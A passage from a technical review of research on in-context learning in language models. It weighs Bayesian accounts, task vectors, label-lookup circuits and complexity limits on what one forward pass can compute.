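| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | Failed more often |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | All failed clearly except GPT-3.5, which deviated in other settings |
| Symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated |

A third test measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about a coin's bias shrank as they saw more flips. A Bayesian learner's uncertainty should roughly halve each time the number of flips quadruples. Uncertainty shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few flips. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

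Failures on long continuations are the least surprising, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of going wrong at least once in 25 steps, and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues make this point, and for this reason they mostly used short continuations and removed outliers. The failures on numbers and on medical text are harder to explain this way, since those continuations had only 40 or 50 values.

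On coin flips, the larger GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that this may be because the newer models were further trained on instructions. This would make sense, because the log-loss argument applies only to next-token training on text, and later training to make a model helpful optimises a different objective.

Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Their results rule out exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, at least in the models they tested, all released in 2023 or earlier. The models could still be approximately Bayesian, depending on how far they depart from exact inference, which pass-or-fail checks don't measure.

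### Reordering and interference

In most prompts, the demonstrations are exchangeable in principle, since a list of labelled film reviews, for example, means the same in any order. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the order still affects accuracy. For each task, they tested ten sets of demonstrations, each in ten orders, on 15 models, including OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano.

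Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 1.97 percentage points when only the order of the demonstrations changed, and 2.25 points when the demonstrations themselves changed. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered more than content (2.34 points against 1.98). A Bayesian learner's answers may well depend on which demonstrations it sees, because different demonstrations are different evidence, but they shouldn't depend on the order at all. The effects are modest, and within most families the larger models varied less. Still, order mattered almost as much as content overall, which is some evidence against the behavioural claim.

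Earlier demonstrations can also interfere with later ones. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear functions and on quadratic functions of two numbers. Each training prompt used a single function. Test prompts began with up to 20 linear examples, switched to up to 20 quadratic ones, and ended with a quadratic query. Without any linear examples, three or more quadratic ones brought the error almost to zero. Each added linear example tended to raise the error. More quadratic examples lowered it again, but each one helped less than the last.

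This may be exactly what Bayes' rule requires of these networks, although it looks like poor reasoning. The function never changed within a prompt during their training, so they had no basis for predicting a change. Suppose each linear example favours "linear" by a factor of 10, and each quadratic example favours "quadratic" by the same factor. A learner that assumes the function never changes will then need ten quadratic examples to cancel ten linear ones.

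The differences between training schedules fit this explanation fairly well. Networks that trained first on linear and then only on quadratic functions recovered fastest, but they also became worse at linear functions, as if they had acquired a strong prior for quadratics. Networks that saw both kinds in random order throughout recovered least. A learner that considers both kinds equally likely and does not expect a change should be slow to abandon a linear hypothesis after many linear examples, although Rød and colleagues find the result surprising. They did not compare the networks with an exact predictor, so this explanation remains a guess. They also warn against applying their numbers to large language models, which learn from text that constantly changes subject.

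### The price of depending on order

If a model is only approximately Bayesian, it is more useful to ask how much its departures cost than whether they exist. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measure the cost in log loss. Let $b$ be the exact Bayesian prediction, $q^g$ the model's prediction when the demonstrations come in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of its predictions over all orders. Then

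$$\mathbb{E}_g\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, q^g)\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J$$

The left side is the average extra loss from using a single order. The first term on the right is the loss that remains after averaging the predictions over orders, and $J$, which is never negative, is the part that comes from order alone. Suppose the Bayesian prediction for heads is 50%, and the model gives 60% with the flips in one order and 40% in the other. The model's average prediction matches the Bayesian one, so the first term is zero. But neither individual prediction matches it, and using a single order adds about 0.03 bits of loss per prediction, which is $J$.

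In practice the extra loss was often small. After 256 coin flips, it was 0.020 bits per flip for the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an open model, and 0.011 for the 14-billion-weight version. Both figures include a small correction that prevents probabilities of zero. On 1,200 exam questions with eight demonstrations each, averaging the 7-billion-weight model's predictions over 16 orders of the demonstrations reduced the loss by only 0.3% and had no clear effect on accuracy. The gain from averaging was much larger when the prompt contained pieces of evidence for answering factual questions, and about ten times as large for Qwen2.5 as for Llama 3.1.

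These results are compatible with the failed martingale checks. If an extra loss of 0.02 bits per flip persisted over 100 generated flips, it would add up to 2 bits, which a sensitive test could detect over many continuations.

Chlon and colleagues also compared the Bayesian reference with simpler rules. Predicting with the raw frequency of heads fits the models badly when there are few flips, because after four heads it gives tails a probability of zero. A better rule adds one to each count, so that the prediction for heads is

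$$\frac{\text{heads} + 1}{\text{flips} + 2}$$

This rule fitted the models about as well as the Bayesian reference did. The rule is itself Bayesian, since it gives exactly the posterior predictive for a learner that starts with every bias of the coin equally likely. A network could therefore predict like a Bayesian by counting heads, without representing any hypotheses about the coin. Chlon and colleagues found that changing the activations that carry these counts changes Qwen2.5's predictions, which suggests that the model relies on something like counting. The evidence supports the behavioural claim for coin flips, but it doesn't support the program account.

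### Perhaps order should matter

Another reply is that the models may be right not to treat the data as exchangeable. Order matters in most text, since stories have beginnings, measurements drift, and teachers often put easy examples first. A Bayesian learner that allows for a drug becoming less effective during the trial would fail the martingale checks even though its reasoning was sound.

Chlon and colleagues have some evidence that order sensitivity is useful, because the mechanism that makes predictions depend on an arbitrary order also lets the model use a meaningful one. Attention alone ignores order, so a transformer needs extra information about each token's position. The researchers altered this information in Qwen2.5 so that every demonstration appeared to begin at the same place. On a task where order was irrelevant, the variation between orders fell about 21-fold, although the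 loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. On a task where the first demonstration had a special role, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

However, this reply makes the behavioural claim empty if taken too far. Any language model's next-token probabilities define a distribution over whole sequences. If that distribution is the learner's only hypothesis, all the model's predictions automatically agree with Bayes' rule. The claim can fail only if its defenders limit the hypotheses in advance. Falck and colleagues limit them to those in which order doesn't matter. Someone who thinks this limit is unfair should specify which order-dependent hypotheses the model uses, and predict from them which orders of the demonstrations will help and which will hurt.

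### Do learning curves have a Bayesian shape?

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, limit the hypotheses to a list of tasks and derive how a model's predictions should improve with more demonstrations. In the simplest case there are two tasks. The right one has prior $\rho$ and gives each demonstration the probability $P$, while the wrong one gives it $Q$. After $n$ demonstrations, the probability of the next one is

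$$p_n = \frac{\rho\,P^{\,n+1} + (1-\rho)\,Q^{\,n+1}}{\rho\,P^{\,n} + (1-\rho)\,Q^{\,n}}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, $P = 0.8$ and $Q = 0.2$, the probability starts at 26%, rises to 38%, 58% and 73% after one, two and three demonstrations, and then approaches 80%. The formula is ordinary model averaging, and it gives an S-shaped curve like those that Bigelow and colleagues took as a sign of selection. Arora and colleagues fitted a version to data with another constant for how much evidence a demonstration provides.

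They first tried the formula on small transformers trained on GINC, the artificial data that Xie and colleagues created. They fitted it to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian formula's typical error was 4.9% of the average probability, compared with 6.2% for a power law and 8.1% for a logistic curve, neither of which has a Bayesian justification. When they fitted whole curves instead, the Bayesian formula had no advantage.

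The Bayesian formula had no clear advantage on real language models either. Across seven models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion weights, the average error was 16.3% for the Bayesian formula, 16.0% for the logistic curve and 16.8% for the power law. Arora and colleagues say that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but don't prove it, because other formulas fit equally well. Many methods produce a curve that rises and then levels off, so its shape doesn't show which one a model used.

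### Recovering a model's beliefs from its continuations

Two learners can make exactly the same next prediction and still hold very different beliefs. A learner that is certain a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 50%. So does a learner that thinks the coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time and considers both equally likely.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, separate such cases by having the model continue the sequence many times. In long continuations from the first learner, the share of heads is always close to 50%. In those from the second, it is close to 20% about half the time and close to 80% the other half. The distribution of these shares is the learner's belief about the coin. Continuations from an empty prompt show its prior, and those from a prompt with data show its posterior. The method does not require access to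 the network's internals.

They applied it to what they call Bayes-filtered transformers, whose training data came from a known two-stage process like the one in the log-loss argument, with a hidden task as the source. One had trained on coins of every possible bias. Given a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, it produced continuations whose shares of ones closely matched the exact posterior, which averages about 18%. Its continuations from an empty prompt matched the uniform prior of its training data. This is stronger evidence than matching predictions, because it shows that both its prior and its posterior were about right.

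The method also reproduced the shift that Raventós and colleagues had found from considering only the training tasks to considering new ones as well. With eight training tasks in linear regression, the recovered prior concentrated on those eight. As the number of tasks grew, the recovered posterior moved towards that of a learner that considers every possible task. In an experiment about drawing balls from urns, the recovered beliefs showed this shift, but a direct comparison of predictions at the same prompt length did not.

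The method gave no clear answer for a regression network trained on eight tasks and given a prompt from a new one. The recovered posterior matched neither of the two reference learners, and Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the network's posterior really differed from both or the method had failed. The method works only if the model's long continuations are close to exchangeable (or, for some kinds of data, have a similar property that allows each value to depend on the one before). This is hard to verify even for small networks, and Aswadi and colleagues say it is unknown whether the method would work on language models. The martingale checks give some reason to doubt that it would, since on coin flips the models failed more often as their continuations got longer. The spread of shares from such a model might reflect drift during the continuations more than the model's posterior at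 the end of the prompt.

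## Whether the model holds a rule inside

The representational claim requires the model to have an internal state that represents the rule and affects its answer. Researchers test this by copying the model's internal activity from one prompt into another. If the model has formed a rule from the demonstrations in the first prompt, it should be able to apply that rule in a second prompt without them.

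### Replacing the demonstrations with a vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, propose that the model works in two steps. A learning step $\mathcal{A}$ turns the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta$, and an application step $f$ uses that vector to answer the query $x$:

$$T(S, x) = f(x;\,\theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

Here $T$ is the whole model. The proposal is stronger than it looks, because attention lets a transformer compare the query with the demonstrations in every layer. A learner that copies the label of the most similar demonstration needs that comparison, so it would fit the formula only if $\theta$ stored the demonstrations themselves.

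To separate the steps, Hendel and colleagues gave the model a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and recorded its internal state at the last arrow, partway through the layers. This state is the task vector. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and, at the same layer, replaced the state at the arrow with the vector. The vector can't contain anything about corn, because the first prompt ended with "Plum", and the second prompt has no demonstrations for the later layers to use. So if the model answers "Yellow", the information about the task must have come from the vector.

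They tried this on 18 tasks, including translation, plurals, capital cities and the next letter of the alphabet, with seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion weights. With the transplanted vectors, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with ordinary prompting. With neither demonstrations nor a vector, they reached only 10–20% accuracy. When a vector conflicted with the prompt, the model usually followed the vector. In one test, the demonstrations gave the last item of a list, and the model normally did the same 95% of the time. After the researchers inserted a vector for "first item", it gave the first item 78% of the time.

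Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry this information. They ran a model on prompts with shuffled labels, replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, they chose the 10 heads out of 448 with the largest effects and added up those heads' average outputs for each task. They call the sum a function vector. Adding it to the model's internal state had these effects on accuracy, averaged over six tasks:

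| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels plus vector | No demonstrations | No demonstrations plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39% | 91% | 6% | 58% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 52% | 97% | 8% | 84% |

The test covered only queries that the model could answer when given ten correct demonstrations, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x, but with the antonym vector it did so 68% of the time.

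Adding the vector in the late layers did very little, so the network seems to need its later layers to carry out the task, with the vector only specifying which task it is. Todd and colleagues compare the vector to a function reference, which lets a computer program call a function stored elsewhere. This fits Chollet's picture of a key that points to a stored program. It also fits task retrieval, since the model could already do every task in the table. They also found that adding two tasks' vectors together could, to some extent, trigger a task that combines the two tasks. That result matters more for the program account, because the program account and retrieval differ over new combinations of skills.

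Later work with stricter controls supports the basic finding. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, corrupted prompts about factual relations and then restored part of Llama-3-8B's internal state from the intact prompts. Restoring about 70 of the state's 4,096 dimensions recovered 79% of the lost accuracy, and restoring all the others recovered none. Restoring random sets of the same number of dimensions had little effect. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, found that prompts for the same task produce increasingly similar states up to the middle layers, after which the states spread out again as the model brings in the query. The layer where the states were most tightly grouped by task was also the best for extracting a task vector.

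### What one vector leaves out

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture that a vector that replaces the demonstrations acts like a single representative demonstration, blended from the original ones. If they are right, the vector is a summary of data rather than a rule, and the model still has to work out what to do with it.

The conjecture makes a testable prediction. Suppose a one-layer regression learner sees a single demonstration whose input and label are the vectors $x_1$ and $y_1$. Up to a constant, its answer to a query $x_q$ is

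$$W x_q = y_1\,(x_1 \cdot x_q)$$

The expression in brackets is a single number, so every answer is a multiple of $y_1$, which makes $W$ a rank-one matrix. Suppose $W$ has to perform a swap, mapping $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$. Both answers must be multiples of $y_1$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ to $y$ then gives $x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$, so $c$ must be 1 or −1. One vector should therefore fail on every swap except copying ($y = x$) and negation ($y = -x$).

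Dong and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using ten demonstrations. They built swaps by mixing a task with its inverse. For example, the answer to "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →" is "d".

| Task | One direction, prompt | One direction, vector | Both directions, prompt | Both directions, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| "go" to "going" | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
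| English to French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |

In the upper-case task, the vector produced the right letter but chose its case almost at random. The two exceptions that the theory allows also held up: the vector copied letters with 98% accuracy and gave antonyms with 73%, against 83% for ordinary prompting. (Antonyms count as negation if words with opposite meanings have roughly opposite vectors.)

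The letter task is the best evidence here because ordinary prompting solved it perfectly. Translation is weaker evidence because prompting itself did badly in both directions at once. The theory covers simplified transformers. A real model's later layers could in principle detect the query's case and use it to choose the output, but in this experiment they evidently didn't. "Swap the case" is also a very short program, so if the vector were the model's whole hypothesis, it would be odd for it to encode French vocabulary but not this rule.

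Still, the vector would have to be an unusually good demonstration, because in a larger Llama model it alone gave 85% accuracy on grammatical tasks, while a single real demonstration gave 56%. Dong and colleagues also inserted a separate vector at every arrow of a short prompt, but with four demonstrations this raised accuracy on swaps only from 70.4% to 72.5%. So a full prompt gives the model something useful that even several vectors don't capture.

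### Looking up labels in the prompt

Once a model has identified the task as naming capitals, its weights can supply "Paris", but they can't supply an arbitrary label. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how Qwen3-4B, an open model with 36 layers, reaches an answer from demonstrations such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends -> foo". Only the demonstrations show what "foo" and "bar" mean.

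They found that each label token stores a value, which is the label's identity, and a key, which is the class of the sentence before it (in this example, pleasant or unpleasant). When the query arrives, later heads compare its class with the stored keys and copy the labels whose keys match.

| Part | Where | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | About 20 heads in layers 10–23 | Write each sentence's class into the label token after it |
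| Query heads | 2 heads in layers 22 and 23 | Supply much of the information about the query's class |
| Readers | About 90 heads in the upper layers | Match the query's class with the keys and copy the labels |
| Gate | A signal at the query, partly from 16 early heads that detect repeats | Opens the lookup if some label has appeared more than once |
| Brakes | 24 heads in layers 22–34 | Push against the most recent label |

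Gao and Gao measured how each change affected the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label, in nats. At a margin of 2 nats, the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the other. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, the values stored at the label tokens in layers 21–29 carried 86% of the effect. When they instead replaced one demonstration's sentence with one from the other class, the margin fell by 2.87 nats, whereas a replacement from the same class moved it by only 0.08 nats. In the eight sharpest readers, the effect of the other-class replacement ran through the keys, not the values.

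Removing twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Removing the brakes raised it by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads. The researchers chose the readers and brakes on one set of prompts and tested them on another, so they didn't just pick heads that happened to matter on the test prompts. No single reader is essential, since removing the most important one lowered the margin by only 0.09 nats.

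The gate exists because a head's attention always has to go somewhere. When these readers have nothing to read, they default to the first token of the prompt, and the gate weakens that default. Its effect shows in the model's behaviour. Qwen3-4B gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, and 96% of the time with six. In prompts without repeated labels, and with the repeat detectors disabled, adding the gate signal cut one strong reader's attention to the first token from 91% to 37%. But only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on the answer passed through the readers in the way the account describes. The researchers could not identify the routes that carried the rest.

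To test the connection from the demonstrations to the answer, Gao and Gao changed one sentence's class, recorded the twenty readers' outputs, and copied only those outputs into a run on the original prompt. This reproduced about 60% of the change in the margin. The same experiment reproduced all of the change in SmolLM3-3B and about half in Llama-3.2-3B. Llama's gate is much weaker, and removing the repeat detectors hurt the answers as predicted only in Qwen. The basic lookup therefore has good support in three models from different developers, but how the models trigger it is less certain.

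Gao and Gao conclude that in-context learning in this setting is retrieval, by which they mean looking up labels in the prompt, not task retrieval. They found "no step that resembles fitting a rule". In their circuit, each matching demonstration makes its label more likely, which is closest to the similarity account.

This is compatible with the task vector results because the tasks differ. Hendel and colleagues' application step runs without attending to the demonstrations, which works when the weights contain the answers. The readers in Gao and Gao's circuit have to read from the label tokens after the query arrives. Gao and Gao's account covers only short sentences, two classes, single-token labels and up to twelve demonstrations, so it may not extend to "square", or even to tasks with many classes.

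### Is choosing a feature choosing a hypothesis?

A lookup still has to match on some feature. Suppose the query after the two demonstrations above is "The soup was delicious". It matches the gorgeous evening in sentiment, which gives "foo", but it matches the cold soup in topic, which gives "bar". If the readers compare all features at once, they measure overall similarity and no hypothesis is needed. But if they match on sentiment because sentiment separates the labels in this prompt, the model has in effect selected "label by sentiment" over "label by topic". That would count as a hypothesis in a useful sense, even though it isn't written as a rule anywhere in the network.

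Gao and Gao's results don't settle which of these happens. Swapping in another sentence of the same class had only a small effect, which suggests that only the class matters. But that effect is an average over many prompts, and incidental similarities would tend to cancel out. They also built each prompt around a single contrast, such as animals against food, so sentences of the same class also tend to be more similar overall.

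Attention in these models can't use later tokens, so the key at the first label can't depend on which feature later demonstrations show to be relevant. The writers therefore can't have chosen the feature there. The two query heads are a more plausible place for the choice, because the query can draw on the whole prompt. Their output is nearly unrelated to the direction in which the keys store the class, and 64% of it lies in the directions that the readers use for matching, compared with 4% for random directions. A good test would keep the query fixed and change the demonstrations so that topic predicts the label instead of sentiment. If the query heads' output changes to match, the model is selecting a feature; otherwise, overall similarity is the better explanation.

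Even if the model does select, it can choose only from features it already represents. The lookup never worked for some features, such as the third letter of a word or rules about digits, however many demonstrations the prompt held. The researchers also could not find these features in the network's state at the query with a simple linear readout. When they wrote suitable keys and query information into the network by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%, so the rest of the circuit could evidently use a feature once it was there. Regression has the same limit when $x^2$ is missing from its features. This limit is a serious problem for the program account, which requires the model to build new rules out of parts.

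Other circuits may be more rule-like. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports attention heads that seem to convert tokens into abstract variables, predict the next variable in the pattern, and then retrieve the token for that variable.

### Flipped labels inside the circuit

Jerry Wei and colleagues had found that only large models follow demonstrations whose labels contradict their ordinary meaning. One explanation was that small models lack the reversed task. Gao and Gao's measurements point to a different one. They wrote the same prompts with natural labels and with the two labels exchanged, then split the margin into a part $R$ that follows the demonstrations and a part $P$ that follows the words' meaning. With natural labels the two parts add up, and with flipped labels they oppose each other:

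| Qwen3 model | Demonstrations, $R$ | Meaning, $P$ | Natural labels, $R + P$ | Flipped labels, $R - P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 1.07 | 1.10 | 2.18 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 3.30 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 5.40 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 6.74 | 1.05 |

The smallest model already has readers, brakes and a working gate. It fails to follow flipped labels because the effects of the demonstrations and of the words' meaning cancel almost exactly. Both effects grow with model size, but the demonstrations' effect grows more, and the heads that suppress the words' meaning also get stronger. In the instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model, both effects were about 2.5 times as large, and their ratio hardly changed.

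The table resembles Bayes' rule, which in logarithms adds the evidence to the prior. The resemblance is partly an artefact, because any two margins can be written as a half-sum plus or minus a half-difference. Adding demonstrations is a better test. Under Bayes' rule, each further independent demonstration multiplies the odds, but the readers seem to have a fixed amount of attention. One of them gave 18% of its attention to the matching labels when there were six and 19% when there were nine. Unless other parts of the network compensate, extra demonstrations would soon stop adding much, contrary to Bayes' rule.

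### Different mechanisms for different training

Whether a network builds a task vector may depend on how varied its training was. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten symbols and its own transition probabilities. The researchers found four circuits, two that use only how often each symbol occurs and two that use pairs of neighbouring symbols.

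One of the pair-based circuits is a counting form of induction head. It works on new chains and needs no summary of the whole chain. The other, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head, converts each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector, averages these vectors over the sequence, and combines the average with the current symbol to predict the next one. When they replaced the average with one from a different chain, the network made predictions that followed that chain instead.

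A simple readout of the averaged vector recovered the posterior over the training chains better than it recovered the transition probabilities. This is probably the clearest case of a network that represents hypotheses and uses them to predict. But the hypotheses are limited to the training chains, and the circuit did badly on new ones. So in these networks, strong evidence for the representational claim is also evidence for task retrieval.

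With fewer than about 94 training chains, the networks learned to recognise chains. With more, they first learned to count. If training continued, networks trained on up to an estimated 7,000 chains would eventually switch to recognition. Gibson and colleagues attribute the threshold of about 94 to a race between the counting and recognition circuits. Slowing the growth of the counting circuit roughly doubled this threshold, and giving the network each chain's identity, which sped up memorising, raised it about tenfold.

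A task vector can also support generalisation to new tasks. In a simplified network without an induction head, the recognition circuit learned to handle new chains if its training was diverse and its vector was large enough to represent all 100 transition probabilities. The vector then described the new chain instead of identifying an old one. Finding a task vector in a language model therefore doesn't show whether the model has recognised a familiar task or summarised a new one.

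Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, studied a case where the best decision rule is known exactly. Their two-layer transformers received labelled points from two random sources and had to identify which source produced a new point. The best rule is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the point is under each source. Suppose both sources are bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. A point at 3 or −3 is about 18 times as likely under the wide source, while a point at 0.5 is nearly three times as likely under the narrow one. Here the test depends only on the point's distance from zero, which a learner that compares directions can't use.

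On problems of this kind, the transformers were right 83% of the time, compared with 84% for a test that knew the true standard deviations. When the sources differed in their centres instead, the transformers were right 78% of the time and the test 85%. The transformers' outputs matched similarity-weighted averaging of the labels only weakly, so the simplest similarity account does not explain these results. But the networks had not learned a fully general test. When the centres shifted further than in training, the correlation between the networks' outputs and the correct log ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.57. Chaudhry and Gadkari call their evidence about the internal mechanism correlational because they did not intervene on the network to test it.

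### Holding several tasks at once

In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B prompts with 20 examples of each of three or four tasks in random order. In all four sets of tasks, every model typically gave noticeable probability to at least two tasks, whereas a model that committed to a single rule should pick one. After sums written in digits, English, French and Spanish, for example, the query "91 + 83 →" led a model to spread its probability over the right answer in several forms. The tasks did not get equal probability: Llama-3 gave more to digits, and GPT-3.5 gave much more to naming a country's capital than to naming its continent.

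This looks like model averaging, and Xiong and colleagues present it as support for the Bayesian account. They also found that mixing the task vectors of different tasks reproduces the effect. That fits averaging better than it fits Chollet's idea that points between stored programs are also programs.

The details fit Bayes' rule less well. The researchers trained a small transformer on prompts that each contained only one task, such as "output the second character" or "output the sixth". Given a mixture of two tasks, it divided its probability roughly in proportion to the examples. A Bayesian learner that assumes one task per prompt would strongly favour the task with more examples. If each example favours its own task by a factor of 9, then 12 examples of one task and 8 of the other give odds of $9^4$, or 6,561 to 1, whereas the proportions give only 3 to 2. The training data contained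 no mixed prompts, so training never rewarded this particular response to them. But one would expect proportional weights if each demonstration counts as a vote for its task, as in Gao and Gao's circuit.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that a seven-layer transformer could produce such weights by testing hypotheses. Their construction runs every task on every demonstration in parallel and marks the tasks whose output equals the label. It then averages each task's marks across the demonstrations and uses that average to weight the task's answer to the query. A task that matches 12 of 20 labels gets a weight of 60%. The procedure checks candidates against the demonstrations, as a search would, but its candidates are a fixed list already contained in the transformer's parameters. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not whether training would find them.

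## What one forward pass can search, and what written hypotheses add

The seven-layer construction by Xiong and colleagues tests every rule on a fixed list at once. Someone who finds that doubling 3 gives too little and then tries squaring it is instead using the result of one test to choose the next. The procedural claim is that models also reach rules by generating and testing candidates. How plausible this is depends on how much of this work fits into one forward pass and how much the model has to write down.

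### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Each layer of a transformer works only with what earlier layers have produced. A longer prompt adds positions for the network to process in parallel, but it adds no layers. Complexity theorists study limits of this kind with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to the output. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a circuit can reproduce a forward pass through $d$ layers with a depth of

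$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d$$

where $d_\oplus$ is the depth of a circuit that adds up a list of numbers. The length of the prompt does not appear in the formula. If addition took a depth of 4, a network with 96 layers would correspond to a circuit of depth 1,635, whether the prompt held ten demonstrations or ten thousand.

The proof assumes that the precision of the network's internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length. Under that assumption, everything one pass can compute lies in $TC^0$, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve if their gates can take majority votes. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), the limit tightens to $AC^0$ if the precision is fixed, and $AC^0$ circuits cannot compute a majority vote.

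Nobody knows exactly how much $TC^0$ excludes. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it could still equal P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, although complexity theorists believe it is much smaller. The AI-generated proofs of October 2026 do not seem to have settled this, since none of the 40 theoretical computer science titles in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) mentions an answer.

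Constant depth also doesn't prevent a network from testing many rules in parallel, but there may be too many to test. A large network might conceivably check all million three-step chains of 100 basic operations, but there are $10^{12}$ six-step chains, more than five times the number of weights in GPT-3. Searching step by step could take far fewer tests. If the network could determine after each operation whether the chain so far was correct, six rounds of 100 tests would be enough. But the rounds have to happen in order, and each one uses up layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) similarly argues that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

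The theorem describes what happens as prompts grow without limit, so it can't show that 96 layers are too few for any particular prompt. A large model has enough layers for a short search. But the theorem makes it unlikely that one forward pass can run a search whose number of successive steps keeps growing with the size of the problem.

### Finding a short rule is hard in the worst case

Besides depth, the difficulty of the search itself is an obstacle. Hirahara's 2022 paper *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any program within given limits on length and running time labels every example in a set correctly. The question had been open for three decades. A learner that selects the shortest program consistent with its demonstrations has to solve a very similar problem.

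Hirahara proved that the problem is NP-hard under randomised reductions. This means a fast method that solved every case would yield fast randomised methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers think no such methods exist, but nobody has proved this.

The difficulty comes from requiring the program to be short. In Hirahara's examples, the ordinary method for solving simultaneous equations quickly finds a rule that fits. The rule picks out certain bits of the input and reports whether an odd number of them are ones. Deciding whether a short program also fits is NP-hard. A model could avoid this difficulty by accepting any rule that fits, but it would then lose the preference for short programs that protects it from memorising.

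In the Minimum Circuit Size Problem, the learner sees the output for every possible input and must decide whether a small circuit could produce them all. As of March 2026, nobody knew whether this problem is NP-complete (Jackman, *XOR-SE in PTIME*, 2026). Hirahara proved hardness for the version in which some outputs are missing, which is closer to a prompt. Earlier hardness results for related problems assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that a standard logic problem takes exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI said that its models had generated a proof that this hypothesis is false (Moon, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, 2026). If the hypothesis is false, those earlier results no longer support any limit on search, but Hirahara's theorem doesn't depend on it.

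### Why familiar rules can still be easy

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Hirahara's proof hides the rule behind what amounts to a one-time encryption scheme, and demonstrations in real prompts rarely hide their rule this way. If nearly all prompts use one of a thousand common rules, a network only has to identify which one applies, which takes about ten bits of information. Training can build the necessary tests into the weights.

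This is amortised inference. It can also work for new members of a familiar family, such as the decision trees that Garg and colleagues' network learned from its prompts. That result gives no evidence that the network tried one tree after another while reading a prompt.

The shortcut isn't guaranteed to work outside the family. *Can Test-time Computation Mitigate Reproduction Bias in Neural Symbolic Regression?* (2025) applies the circuit bound to networks that write a formula to fit a set of numbers, one symbol at a time. Such a network must choose each symbol within a fixed number of layers, even if the best choice depends on how well the finished formula would fit. It may have learned which symbols usually work for formulas like those in training, but an unusual formula would require more calculation than a single pass may allow.

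### What written steps add

A model that writes out its intermediate results gets another forward pass for every token, and each pass can read what the earlier ones wrote. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, measures how much computational power this adds. The table combines its results with others that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect. All the results assume logarithmic precision, and those in the two middle rows also assume a simplified form of attention that averages only the highest-scoring positions.

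| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about $\log n$ | At most $TC^0$ |
| About $n$ | At most what a computer can do in about $n^2$ steps |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly P |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

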